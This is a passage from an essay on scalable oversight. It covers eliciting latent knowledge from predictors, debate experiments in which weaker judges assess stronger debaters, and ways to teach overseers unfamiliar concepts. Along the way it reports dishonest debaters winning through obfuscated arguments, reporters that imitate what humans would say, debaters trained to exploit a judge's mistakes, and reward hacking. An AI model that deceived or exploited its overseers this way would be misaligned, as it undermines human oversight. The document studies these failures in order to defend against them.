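The demand about cost is economic, because somebody may build the unsafe system if the safe one is much more expensive. But some buyers would pay the higher price, and for them the objection to honest assistants is much weaker. Their assistants could spend as long as necessary explaining the transistor effect in terms of familiar physics. Nobody would need to adopt a ready-made net full of unfamiliar categories, because people turned to that only when science proved too expensive.

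Allowing more resources for teaching would therefore make some out-of-reach concepts learnable, though perhaps not all, since nobody has shown that people could eventually learn everything gradient descent can find. It would not help an overseer who has to decide within ten minutes, unless the lesson took place beforehand. A plant's owner could reasonably pay once for an expensive course about R and use it for years, but only after somebody had realised the course was needed.

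### Would people recognise the right translation?

Christiano and colleagues see some hope even under ontology mismatch, because people may find it much easier to understand a model they already have than to discover it. They imagine that aliens simulating our universe give us the code, along with a program that displays the simulation as video. Working out the universe's underlying rules through science might have taken us tens of thousands of years. With the running code and a video of familiar people, we might match one to the other within a few years. Once somebody found the right correspondence, it might "click into place".

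They do not accept this as a solution. They want a procedure that lets people tell, for any model, that a correspondence is right. Answers that look right are not enough to show this, because a human simulator would also produce them.

Their caution has a basis in logic. In logical terms, training the reporter is a search for an interpretation, an assignment of words to parts of the network that makes the trainers' sentences true. Many interpretations usually meet this condition. One might assign the word "diamond" to the network's representation of eggs and adjust everything else to fit. Such interpretations become easier to find as the network gets larger relative to the list of sentences. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. A reporter could even predict what the trainers would say and then construct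 an interpretation that makes it true. Its translations would be faithful under that interpretation, but the interpretation would be useless.

The trainers therefore need another way to identify the intended interpretation. They could check the reporter's answers against the facts, but for hard questions that amounts to automating science. Or they could check its dictionary against what the network computes internally, which amounts to automating interpretability, the study of how networks work. According to this critique, eliciting latent knowledge reduces to one of these two projects, and interpretability is the better choice because the aim was to find out what the predictor believes, whether or not it is true. Interpretability experts could label parts of the network for the reporter to learn from, and track each category from when it first appears in training.

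The critique is persuasive about ordinary words, because an expert who can follow the network's calculations has evidence about what "diamond" refers to that no list of correct answers provides. It is less persuasive about the transistor effect. The expert might find the part of the network responsible for the effect and see that the predicted image no longer depends on the diamond, but still be unable to say what that part represents.

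That may be enough to raise an alarm. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, describes an attempt to tell whether a diamond really stays in the vault or only appears to, by looking at how the model arrives at its prediction. The center now describes its research as a search for formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behavior, which is much closer to interpretability than to automated science.

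### Questions the overseer can already ask

Christiano and colleagues restrict the problem to questions that already mean something to the person and have an unambiguous answer. They accept that important events may happen that people can't understand or even ask about. With a complete solution, the vault's owner would therefore learn that the diamond was gone, but the explanation given could be chance or "something beyond my ken".

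In the plant, an honest reporter would be more useful for some questions than for others. Suppose the pump is sound and R has a 10% chance of bursting the tank.

| The overseer asks | Honest answer in the overseer's terms | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|
| Is the pump faulty? | No | Continues |
| Is everything well, as far as your list goes? | Yes | Continues |
| How likely is the tank to burst? | 10% | Shuts down |

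The overseer's word "well" covers R, so the second answer is honest but disastrous. The third answer is enough for the overseer to decide correctly, because at 10% continuing is worth −1. The overseer needs the concept of a burst tank and a reason to trust the figure, but not the concept of R. An honest debater could also argue about the burst instead of the reaction, but without a trustworthy reporter the opponent can simply dispute the number.

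Christiano and colleagues defend their restriction by arguing that most of what people need to protect is familiar. If AI systems keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can postpone questions they do not yet understand. The reporter must tell whether things look normal for the normal reason. Somebody on camera may look healthy because they are healthy, or because a machine has replaced them with a convincing copy. The reporter does not have to explain how the machine made the copy, but it must not say that nothing unusual happened.

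An answer can be useful even when the person's theory is wrong. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and an AI system that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, "miasma" is an acceptable answer, since these people use the word for whatever makes guests fall ill together. It would be misleading if somebody had poisoned the guests.

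The restriction causes trouble when the value of something depends on a distinction the person cannot draw. In 1763 people used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that nobody could yet tell apart. Suppose a vault held jadeite, an AI system planned to convert it into nephrite, and only jadeite would turn out to matter to the owners. If they asked whether the jade would still be there tomorrow, an honest reporter could say yes. It would do better to add that the answer leaves out something the owners have no concept for. But a very capable system might have to attach this warning to almost everything it said, and the owners would still not know what they stood to lose.

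### Will AI systems share human categories?

All of this matters less if capable AI systems end up with much the same categories as people. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, they will, because some ways of dividing up the world are so useful that very different minds arrive at them. John Wentworth, who works on the hypothesis, thinks it accounts for most of his disagreement with the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he describes Yudkowsky as expecting AI systems to think in fundamentally alien categories, at least where it matters. A faithful translation of a human concept into those categories would then be very long, or in the extreme case too long to fit in the system. Wentworth gives this view a probability of about 10–20%.

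Yudkowsky's reply beneath the post is more moderate than that summary. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects concepts about actions to diverge more, and concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings to diverge most. His example is "easy to understand", a category that might not exist in a system with nothing like effort. If he is right, an honest explainer could have trouble choosing a lesson that suits its pupil. Another reader objected that a system could learn what people find easy by studying them from the outside, as a person could with intelligent aliens.

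*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* also expects people and machines to share some categories but not others, though it divides them differently. Concepts of things people perceive, such as dogs and tables, are likely to survive, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are likely to become alien. People have replaced their basic physics since the ancient Greeks but kept their concept of a dog, and a more capable system would presumably continue to replace basic physics. Specialised concepts, like that of a pawn in chess, serve a purpose, so a system with new purposes will invent new concepts. On this view, the diamond would remain in the machine's picture of the world, while R and the transistor effect are the sort of concepts people would lack.

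Wentworth's side of the dispute also has some mathematics. *Natural Latents* (2025) asks when one agent can be sure of translating its concepts into another's. A natural latent is a hidden variable Λ that meets two conditions. It accounts for everything that the observations x₁, …, xₙ have to do with one another, so that

P(x₁, …, xₙ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × … × P(xₙ | Λ)

The observations also represent R redundantly, so an agent can work it out without relying on any single one. The temperature of a well-stirred tank with a hundred good thermometers comes close to meeting both conditions. Once the temperature is known, one thermometer's error doesn't help predict another's, and losing a thermometer hardly affects the estimate. *Natural Latents* proves that conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient for guaranteed translation. The agents still have to discover which word goes with which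 part of the world. If R were a pattern that appeared only in thousands of combined readings, and vanished if a few were missing, it would fail the redundancy condition. A translation might still exist, but it would not be guaranteed.

Recent evidence on whether real networks share human concepts is mixed and mostly indirect. *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (2025) cites research in which networks of different designs and sizes learned remarkably similar representations, even from different data. This research compares only machines, so it shows at most that they converge with one another. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) includes brains in the comparison. High-level brain regions and neural networks both tend to arrange information in an "abstract" form that helps them apply what they have learned to new situations, though the arrangement is seldom perfect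 in realistic settings. A person and a network could both arrange information this way and still have different concepts.

On the other side, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites work by Hewitt and colleagues as evidence that people and machines do not necessarily share concepts. It also distinguishes the claim that all neural systems will learn the same concepts from a claim about which concepts they can learn. A judge who has never encountered the AI system's idea of R can still follow a dispute about it if the judge can learn the idea in the time available. Comparisons between networks and brains cannot show whether the judge can learn it, because they measure what each has already learned.

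## Experiments with judges who know less than the debaters

Nearly every experiment on debate has used judges who had not read a text the debaters had read, or who reasoned less well than the debaters. Hardly any has used judges who lacked a concept, which is the overseer's problem with R. The experiments are still relevant because they show how much a judge can gain from a debate when the judge understands the words.

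### Judges who had not read the text

In 2022, according to Kenton and colleagues, Parrish and colleagues had people argue for one or two turns over hard reading-comprehension questions, but the arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues had more success a year later with a longer format, in which debaters could quote the text and the judge decided when to stop. They used only hard questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long texts. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as debaters and judges.

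The judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The reported p-value is 0.04, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in 25 if the two formats were equally good. If the verdicts are independent, the margins of error are roughly 6 points for debate and 9 for consultancy, so debate's advantage could be much smaller or larger than 10 points. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

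The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Michael and colleagues think this is because GPT-4 quoted less useful evidence and lied badly. Judges could often tell when a lone GPT-4 consultant was defending the wrong answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the AI debaters stronger. GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model selected the one most likely to persuade. A program marked every quotation that matched the story. Each debate lasted three rounds, with a transcript of at most 900 words. The 21 human judges had passed a training and test phase.

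| Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | – |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Khan and colleagues used 200 questions in their human experiments, so the results have a margin of error of about five points either way. They conclude that weak judges can supervise strong debaters, at least on this task. In their tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate.

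Kenton and colleagues extended the result to two more kinds of hidden text, Wikipedia articles and experts' explanations of graduate-level science questions. They used 128 questions per task, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and four language models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy or alone, except that the weakest judge did no better with debate than alone. Every judge did best when it read the article itself.

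A judge who has not read a story still knows the concepts in it or can learn them from its text. Suppose the debate is over whether a ship's captain lied to his crew because he feared a mutiny or because he was hiding a stowaway. The judge has never heard of this captain but knows what lies, mutinies and stowaways are. Even if the plot depends on an invented machine, the author had to explain the machine to ordinary readers, and a debater can quote the explanation. The judge also sees both answers at the start, so both are in the judge's state space. The judge lacks only facts about the story, which the debaters can supply by quoting it.

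Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan and colleagues' data, judges who saw only the quotations did better than judges who saw both the quotations and the arguments. The debaters apparently helped mainly by finding the right passages.

Michael and colleagues also examined the debates that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged each with its causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round. None of the categories covers a judge who did not grasp a concept. The closest category, debates that even an attentive judge would find confusing, accounts for 4%. Michael and colleagues note that they tested only a limited kind of expertise, privileged access to a text, and that debate might work differently where the gap in knowledge is larger.

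### Judges who could read everything but reasoned less well

Kenton and colleagues also ran debates in which nothing was hidden. The questions covered school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, college subjects and graduate-level science. Debate still beat consultancy on these tasks, but it hardly improved on leaving the judge alone:

| Judge | Accuracy with a debate, compared with answering alone |
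|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

They consider the two middle rows the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger party to learn from. They also suspect that training had prepared the judges to answer questions rather than weigh two sides.

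Some transcripts suggest another reason. Kenton and colleagues studied twelve logic debates in which the strongest judge chose wrongly. In eleven, the judge made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument. In those cases, the judge received the right objection in familiar words but could not use it. Fritz and Lederman would call this a failure to process a claim, which can happen even when the judge has every concept in the claim.

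Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge like this. One model solves a problem and argues for its solution, a second model, the critic, agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. In the baseline, the first model argues alone. This is fairer than ordinary consultancy because the model never has to defend an answer it would not have given. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

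The judges were scored by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of the solutions a judge calls correct that really are correct with the share of the correct solutions that the judge accepts. If 70% of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

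| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions (p < 0.001) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (p < 0.01) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (p < 0.01) |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (p = 0.23) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (p = 0.93) |

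Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairings that gained and failed for the other two. In the correct verdicts they reviewed, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking 67–82% of the time when it judged without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. They warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique helped as much as a full debate with rebuttals.

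Their second condition is the harder one for an overseer who has never heard of R. A judge can check a critic's objection to a program by working through the input on which the program supposedly fails. The overseer has no similar way to check the claim "this tank is going autocatalytic", and will have to take the critic's word for it or ignore it.

### People judging unfamiliar subjects

Two recent experiments used people as judges without hiding a text from them. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 participants across five conditions. In the basic debate condition, participants chose between two statements about a little-known scientific development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%), although participants became more confident.

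These figures support debate less strongly than they first appear to. With about a hundred people per condition, the final 57.6% has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so it is hard to distinguish from guessing. The nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance. The debate group also happened to start ten points lower, which left more wrong answers to correct. Pooling judgements helped. When groups voted after reading the debate, with each vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = 0.028).

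Another condition comes close to testing whether a debate can teach. After a debate about one statement, participants answered a question about a different statement on the same topic. Someone who had learned what mirror life is, for example, should do better on any question about it. Accuracy was 58.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 67%, compared with 50.6% for the earlier statements. Carro and colleagues take the similar scores in the two debate conditions as a sign that the benefit carries over, but the interval includes 50%, so there may have been no benefit to carry over. Many of the topics also require no new concept. One is whether supersonic airliners ever flew commercially, and a person who wrongly thinks they did not still knows what such an aircraft would be.

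*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested 192 judges who could question a language model freely and knew that it was usually, but not always, right. Each judge answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Half of them first read one argument for each of the two possible answers.

| Who answered | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
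|---|---|---|
| Participants before any help | 55% | 51–58% |
| Participants who questioned the model | 69% | 65–73% |
| Participants who also read both arguments | 73% | 69–77% |
| The model alone | 75% | – |

Reading both arguments gave no significant advantage overall, although in an exploratory analysis it helped when the model was wrong. Both groups would have done at least as well by copying the model's answer every time. In a second study, participants checked a model's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

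The Lojban questions probably come closest in these studies to testing judges who lack a relevant concept. A person who has never seen the language may have no idea what kind of rule a sentence could break. However, the main analyses pool the Lojban questions with those on law and medicine, so they do not show whether arguments helped less when the subject was less familiar.

### Why the results disagree

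The studies disagree partly because they compared debate with different things. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate, and found a gain. Recchia and colleagues compared two groups who both had help from a model, and found no gain, although their participants also improved on their initial answers, from about 56% to 69%. A before-and-after gain therefore shows that the judge learned something useful, but not that the judge needed an opposing debater to learn it.

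How debate compares with consultancy also depends on how often the consultant, the lone adviser, defends the right answer. Michael et al., Khan et al. and Kenton et al. all had the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts such a consultant is right only half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. In Recchia et al.'s experiment, the model was right on three questions out of four, so a judge could do well by trusting it. Kenton et al. saw the same effect when they let the AI system choose its side. On questions with no hidden text, where it chose correctly 84% of the time, debate was no more accurate overall than consultancy, and it was less accurate with the weaker judges.

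Khan and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges greatly, while Carro and colleagues found mixed effects. In the second study, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85.3% to 79.0% after it read debates, though this drop was not quite significant, and GPT-5.2's rose from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044). Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. Their AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training and scored high before reading the debates, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges could not have known the right answer without the story.

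If that explanation is correct, it supports using debate when the overseer lacks facts about R, but it does not show whether debate would help an overseer who lacks the concept of R. Such an overseer has even more to gain than a judge who has not read a story, but is much less able to use what the debaters provide.

Irving and colleagues originally proposed that debaters practise against the judge for a reward, but none of the debaters in these experiments had done so. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that trained debaters. In one, by Wells and colleagues, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, Kenton and a different team found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score should measure.

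### Physics puzzles with unfamiliar concepts

The project that comes closest to testing judges who lack the necessary concepts is also one of the oldest. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates they ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people as both debaters and judges.

The researchers had tried questions about texts but settled on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, partly because these require concepts that the judge finds unfamiliar and confusing. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. The level stays the same because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. The bubble doesn't change this, since the air in it weighs almost nothing.

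A judge can understand all three answers without the concept of displacement, but needs it to follow the argument. The overseer of the chemical plant is in the same position, since someone who has never heard of R can understand "continue" and "shut down". In the debates about stories, by contrast, both the answers and the arguments used ordinary concepts.

Barnes and colleagues needed questions that attentive judges would often get wrong but debaters could answer reliably and from understanding. One question, about the strange behaviour of a Slinky, a toy made of a loose metal spring, caused problems. Videos show clearly what it does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. Barnes and colleagues do not expect debate to work when a debater can say only that something has been observed to happen. That excludes the version of R that the AI system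 cannot put into words. The questions they kept are probably about learnable concepts, because the experimenters could study the answers until they understood a problem better than the judges did.

Barnes and colleagues first planned to show written debates to many online workers. They would compare the workers' accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which could be right or wrong. But the workers hurried, so the researchers turned to better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

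They then set a demanding target. Judges should choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and everyone involved should feel that a dishonest debater is at a real disadvantage. They could assess this more quickly than a statistical comparison with baselines, and it let them change the rules whenever a debate went wrong. The 90% figure was their goal rather than a success rate they achieved.

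The dishonest debaters could win by ignoring a question or pretending not to understand it. They could also get the judge to see the whole problem in the wrong terms, and then make a series of claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent the time attacking those claims did worse than one who built their own argument. The team later added cross-examination to deal with ambiguous terms, but still had not solved the problem of obfuscated arguments.

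An hour might well be enough to teach an interested adult about displacement, but in a debate the honest side has to teach the concept while an opponent tries to confuse the judge. That may be why the judges failed, but the results don't show whether they lacked the concepts or understood them and lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. To distinguish these explanations, Barnes and colleagues would have needed a second group of judges who already knew the physics.

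### Opposing experts in court

Courts put two experts in front of a less knowledgeable judge long before anyone proposed AI debate. The United States Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision listed contrary evidence and cross-examination among the safeguards against weak expert testimony. An opposing expert might explain, for example, that a study had no control group, which would show jurors who had never thought about control groups why the study was unreliable.

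Levett and Kovera tested this in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence* (2008). Mock jurors read a written trial in which the research behind a defence expert's testimony was either sound or flawed. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version discussed the defence expert's methods. The opposing testimony did not make jurors better at telling sound research from flawed. It made them more sceptical of expert testimony in general, and they convicted more often whether or not the prosecution expert had discussed the methods.

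These invented numbers show why the difference between scepticism and sensitivity matters:

| Jurors | Trust sound testimony | Trust flawed testimony | Right if half is flawed | Right if three quarters is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an opposing expert | 70% | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| More sceptical | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| More sensitive to flaws | 70% | 30% | 70% | 70% |

Scepticism alone does not make a judge more accurate when half the testimony is flawed, but it does when most of the testimony is flawed. An experimenter who looks only at accuracy could then mistake the judge's scepticism for understanding.

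The AI experiments show signs of both scepticism and sensitivity. In the experiment of Recchia and colleagues, talking to the model multiplied the odds people gave its answer by about five, or by about three if they had first read arguments on both sides. Reading both arguments did not significantly widen the gap between how far people followed the model when it was right and when it was wrong, so their caution looks more like the jurors' scepticism. Elasky and colleagues found something closer to sensitivity. In the pairings where a critic helped, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

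The difference may come from what the judges could check. A model can test a critic's objection to a program, but a juror who has just heard of control groups, or an overseer who has just heard of R, can see only that two experts disagree, and would naturally be sceptical.

### A direct test

A direct test needs a concept that the judges certainly lack, a debate that depends on it, and a comparison group that learned it beforehand. The following design uses a simulated version of the chemical plant.

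The experimenters would invent R, a pattern in how several sensor readings change together, so that no person could have met it before and no language model could have found it in its training data. They would then test it on volunteers. Those who hear only its name and a one-sentence description should sort records with and without R no better than chance, because otherwise the name and description would be enough to teach the concept. Those who take a short course should sort the records well, because otherwise people might be unable to learn it.

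The judges would decide whether the plant should continue or shut down, so the list of answers would not mention R. The correct answer would depend on R in some cases and only on the pump in others. In some cases, the debater for shutdown would warn of R when it was absent, so that a judge could not succeed just by believing or rejecting every warning. Half of the judges would first take the course on R, and the others would take an equally long course on an irrelevant part of the plant. Within each half, some judges would see a debate and others would see only the plant's records.

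Two possible sets of results, with invented figures for the cases that depend on R, might look like this:

| Judges | Correct if debate conveys the concept | Correct if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Not taught, no debate | 50% | 50% |
| Not taught, debate | 82% | 55% |
| Taught, no debate | 65% | 65% |
| Taught, debate | 85% | 85% |

If the untaught judges did badly on R but as well as the taught judges on the pump, the likely cause would be the missing concept rather than poor debating or inattention. With one verdict per judge, the experimenters would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 75%.

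After the debate, the judges would sort a fresh set of records without help. A judge who picked the right side but could not recognise R afterwards would have reached the verdict without learning the concept, and would need another debate the next time R appeared. Another group could spend the same amount of time with a single honest explainer. If they did better than the judges who saw a debate, the opponent's interference would have hurt those judges more than its criticism helped them.

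## Teaching the judge new concepts in stages

A judge who lacks a concept could learn it before the debate starts, instead of while the debaters are arguing over it. The judge could then practise on old cases whose answers nobody disputes.

### The procedure

For the chemical plant, the lesson and the debate might go like this:

1. Find the concept the dispute needs. Each debater lists the terms its case depends on and says how each would affect the verdict. The debater for shutdown lists "self-accelerating reaction".
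2. List its prerequisites. The overseer has to know what a rate of warming is, and that the rate can itself increase. If the overseer cannot read a temperature graph, the lesson starts there.
3. Teach each concept with examples that both debaters accept. These could be records from past shifts for which inspectors later established whether R had occurred.
4. Test the judge on new cases with known answers. The overseer sorts twenty unfamiliar records without help from either debater.
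5. Argue the disputed case. Only now do the debaters turn to today's tank.

Listing the prerequisites requires knowing what the judge already understands. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a language model should track what its user knows and misunderstands, and choose its explanations accordingly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes the same for machines that make scientific discoveries. It also suggests testing, much as in the fourth step, whether scientists can solve problems after the machine's lesson that they could not solve before.

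### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

The closest trial of such a lesson used chess. The AI system AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, so it did not start from human ideas about strategy. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

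AlphaZero picks a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position along the way, its network computes a long list of numbers, its activations. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that it had considered. They represented a concept as another list of numbers, v, and looked for the v with the smallest total size that satisfied

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

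Here zₜ⁺ is the activations at step t of the preferred continuation, and zₜ⁻ is those of a worse one. The product measures how strongly the concept is present, so v represents a concept that is at least as strong in the better continuation at every step. Keeping v small removes irrelevant detail. The researchers focused on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move, since these positions probably involve something AlphaZero learned late.

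Two filters then reduced the list. The first tested whether a concept was teachable, using an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained this early version on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter kept only concepts that activations from AlphaZero's own games captured better than activations from human games did, and it removed 27.1% of the remainder. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates survived both. The rejected candidates were not all unteachable concepts, because many were ideas people already had or patterns that fitted a single position.

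Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and afterward tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
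| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Schut and colleagues report that the fourth player improved by 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15. Together the players went from 13 correct solutions to 24. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but that seems to be a mistake. Eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles can't produce a standard error below about 0.32. With a standard error of 0.32, the gain is still statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. Schut and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept.

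### A concept, or only better answers?

The final puzzles were new, so the grandmasters could not have solved them by remembering AlphaZero's moves. They had learned something more general, but it may not have been the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for complicated and counterintuitive moves, although they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. Every test puzzle came from one of the taught concepts, so a player who had learned only to distrust the natural move would seldom have answered wrongly because of it.

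A comparison lesson could have settled this, but the researchers did not give the grandmasters one. They did give one to some of the AI students, who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less than those who studied a concept. The students who studied a concept also got better at random positions, which suggests that concept lessons partly teach general skill.

One of the concepts shows how hard the question is. Two puzzles illustrate it. In the first, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero moves the bishop further forward, provoking a pawn move that weakens the black king, and then retreats it to the same natural square. It can later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that works only because that pawn has moved. In the second, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares an unusual pawn sacrifice near its own king.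 Schut and colleagues admit that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. The player who studied this concept improved their score from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4, so they got better at using an idea that nobody, including the researchers, could properly describe.

A judge learning a new concept would probably benefit from both examples and a definition. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* reports that participants in a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues could not reliably work out a relational concept (one about how things relate to each other, such as "grandparent") from examples, but they could apply a definition that a computer program had learned from those examples. However, a written definition can be applied mechanically, so applying one correctly is weaker evidence of understanding than recognising cases unaided.

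The judge should also take the test without AI help. *Preparing Students for AI-Powered Materials Discovery* (2026) describes research in which students who relied on AI did well on the tasks they had practised but then struggled to apply the knowledge independently. It also cites experiments by Shaw and Nave in which AI assistance made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and inflated their confidence even after errors. A judge who feels sure they understand R may therefore be mistaken.

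### New words for machine concepts

A debater who has taught a concept needs a name for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide up the world differently and should invent new words to bridge the gap. Chess players can discuss a game efficiently because they have words like "fork" and "pin". A paragraph-long description might convey the same idea, but it would be hard to use inside another sentence.

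Hewitt and colleagues also think an invented word would remind people that a machine's concept probably differs from the human one. Researchers once found a single unit in a neural network that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think this name encourages people to assume that the two concepts are the same.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They add that a new word is useful only if it names something within the learner's reach. They borrow this from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone of things that a learner can do with help but not yet alone.

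The researchers tried the method on the concept of a good response, as judged by the language model Gemma's own ratings. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word and adjusted only its numbers, until requests containing it produced the kind of response that Gemma rated highly. Gemma then gave an average score of 3.8 to responses meant to be extremely "good" in this new sense, and 3.2 to those meant to be extremely "not good". When the researchers asked for a tiramisu recipe, the "good" response was effusive and the "not good" one was a refusal. A person could learn something from such examples, but the experiment did not test whether people who used the word could then predict Gemma's ratings.

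In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked Gemma what its new words meant. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that made it answer in a single sentence. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models treated "lack" as a word for brevity, though no person would. A machine teacher could therefore give a judge a synonym that works between machines but misleads the judge.

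The researchers check an explanation by substituting it for the new word and measuring whether the model behaves the same way. Across seven concepts, the new words closed an average of 92% of the gap between Gemma's normal behaviour and the training examples. Gemma's longer explanations closed 83%, and its best one-word synonyms only 39%. One new word, which made Gemma say "like" more often, closed the whole gap, but Gemma's explanation of it closed only 32%, so the explanation left out most of what Gemma had learned to do.

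All the learners in this experiment were language models, but the same check would work with people. One group could learn R from examples and write an explanation, and another could read only the explanation. If the second group sorted new records differently from the first, something would have been lost in the explanation.

### Lessons for judges in patent cases

Courts already teach judges about unfamiliar technology during disputes between opposing parties. In 1996 the United States Supreme Court held that only the court may interpret a patent, including its technical terms. *An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges*, published by the World Intellectual Property Organization, describes several methods that courts in different countries use to help judges understand the technology. The parties may give a tutorial or write a joint primer on the undisputed background.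 They may also submit a statement of which parts of the field's common knowledge they agree on and which they dispute.

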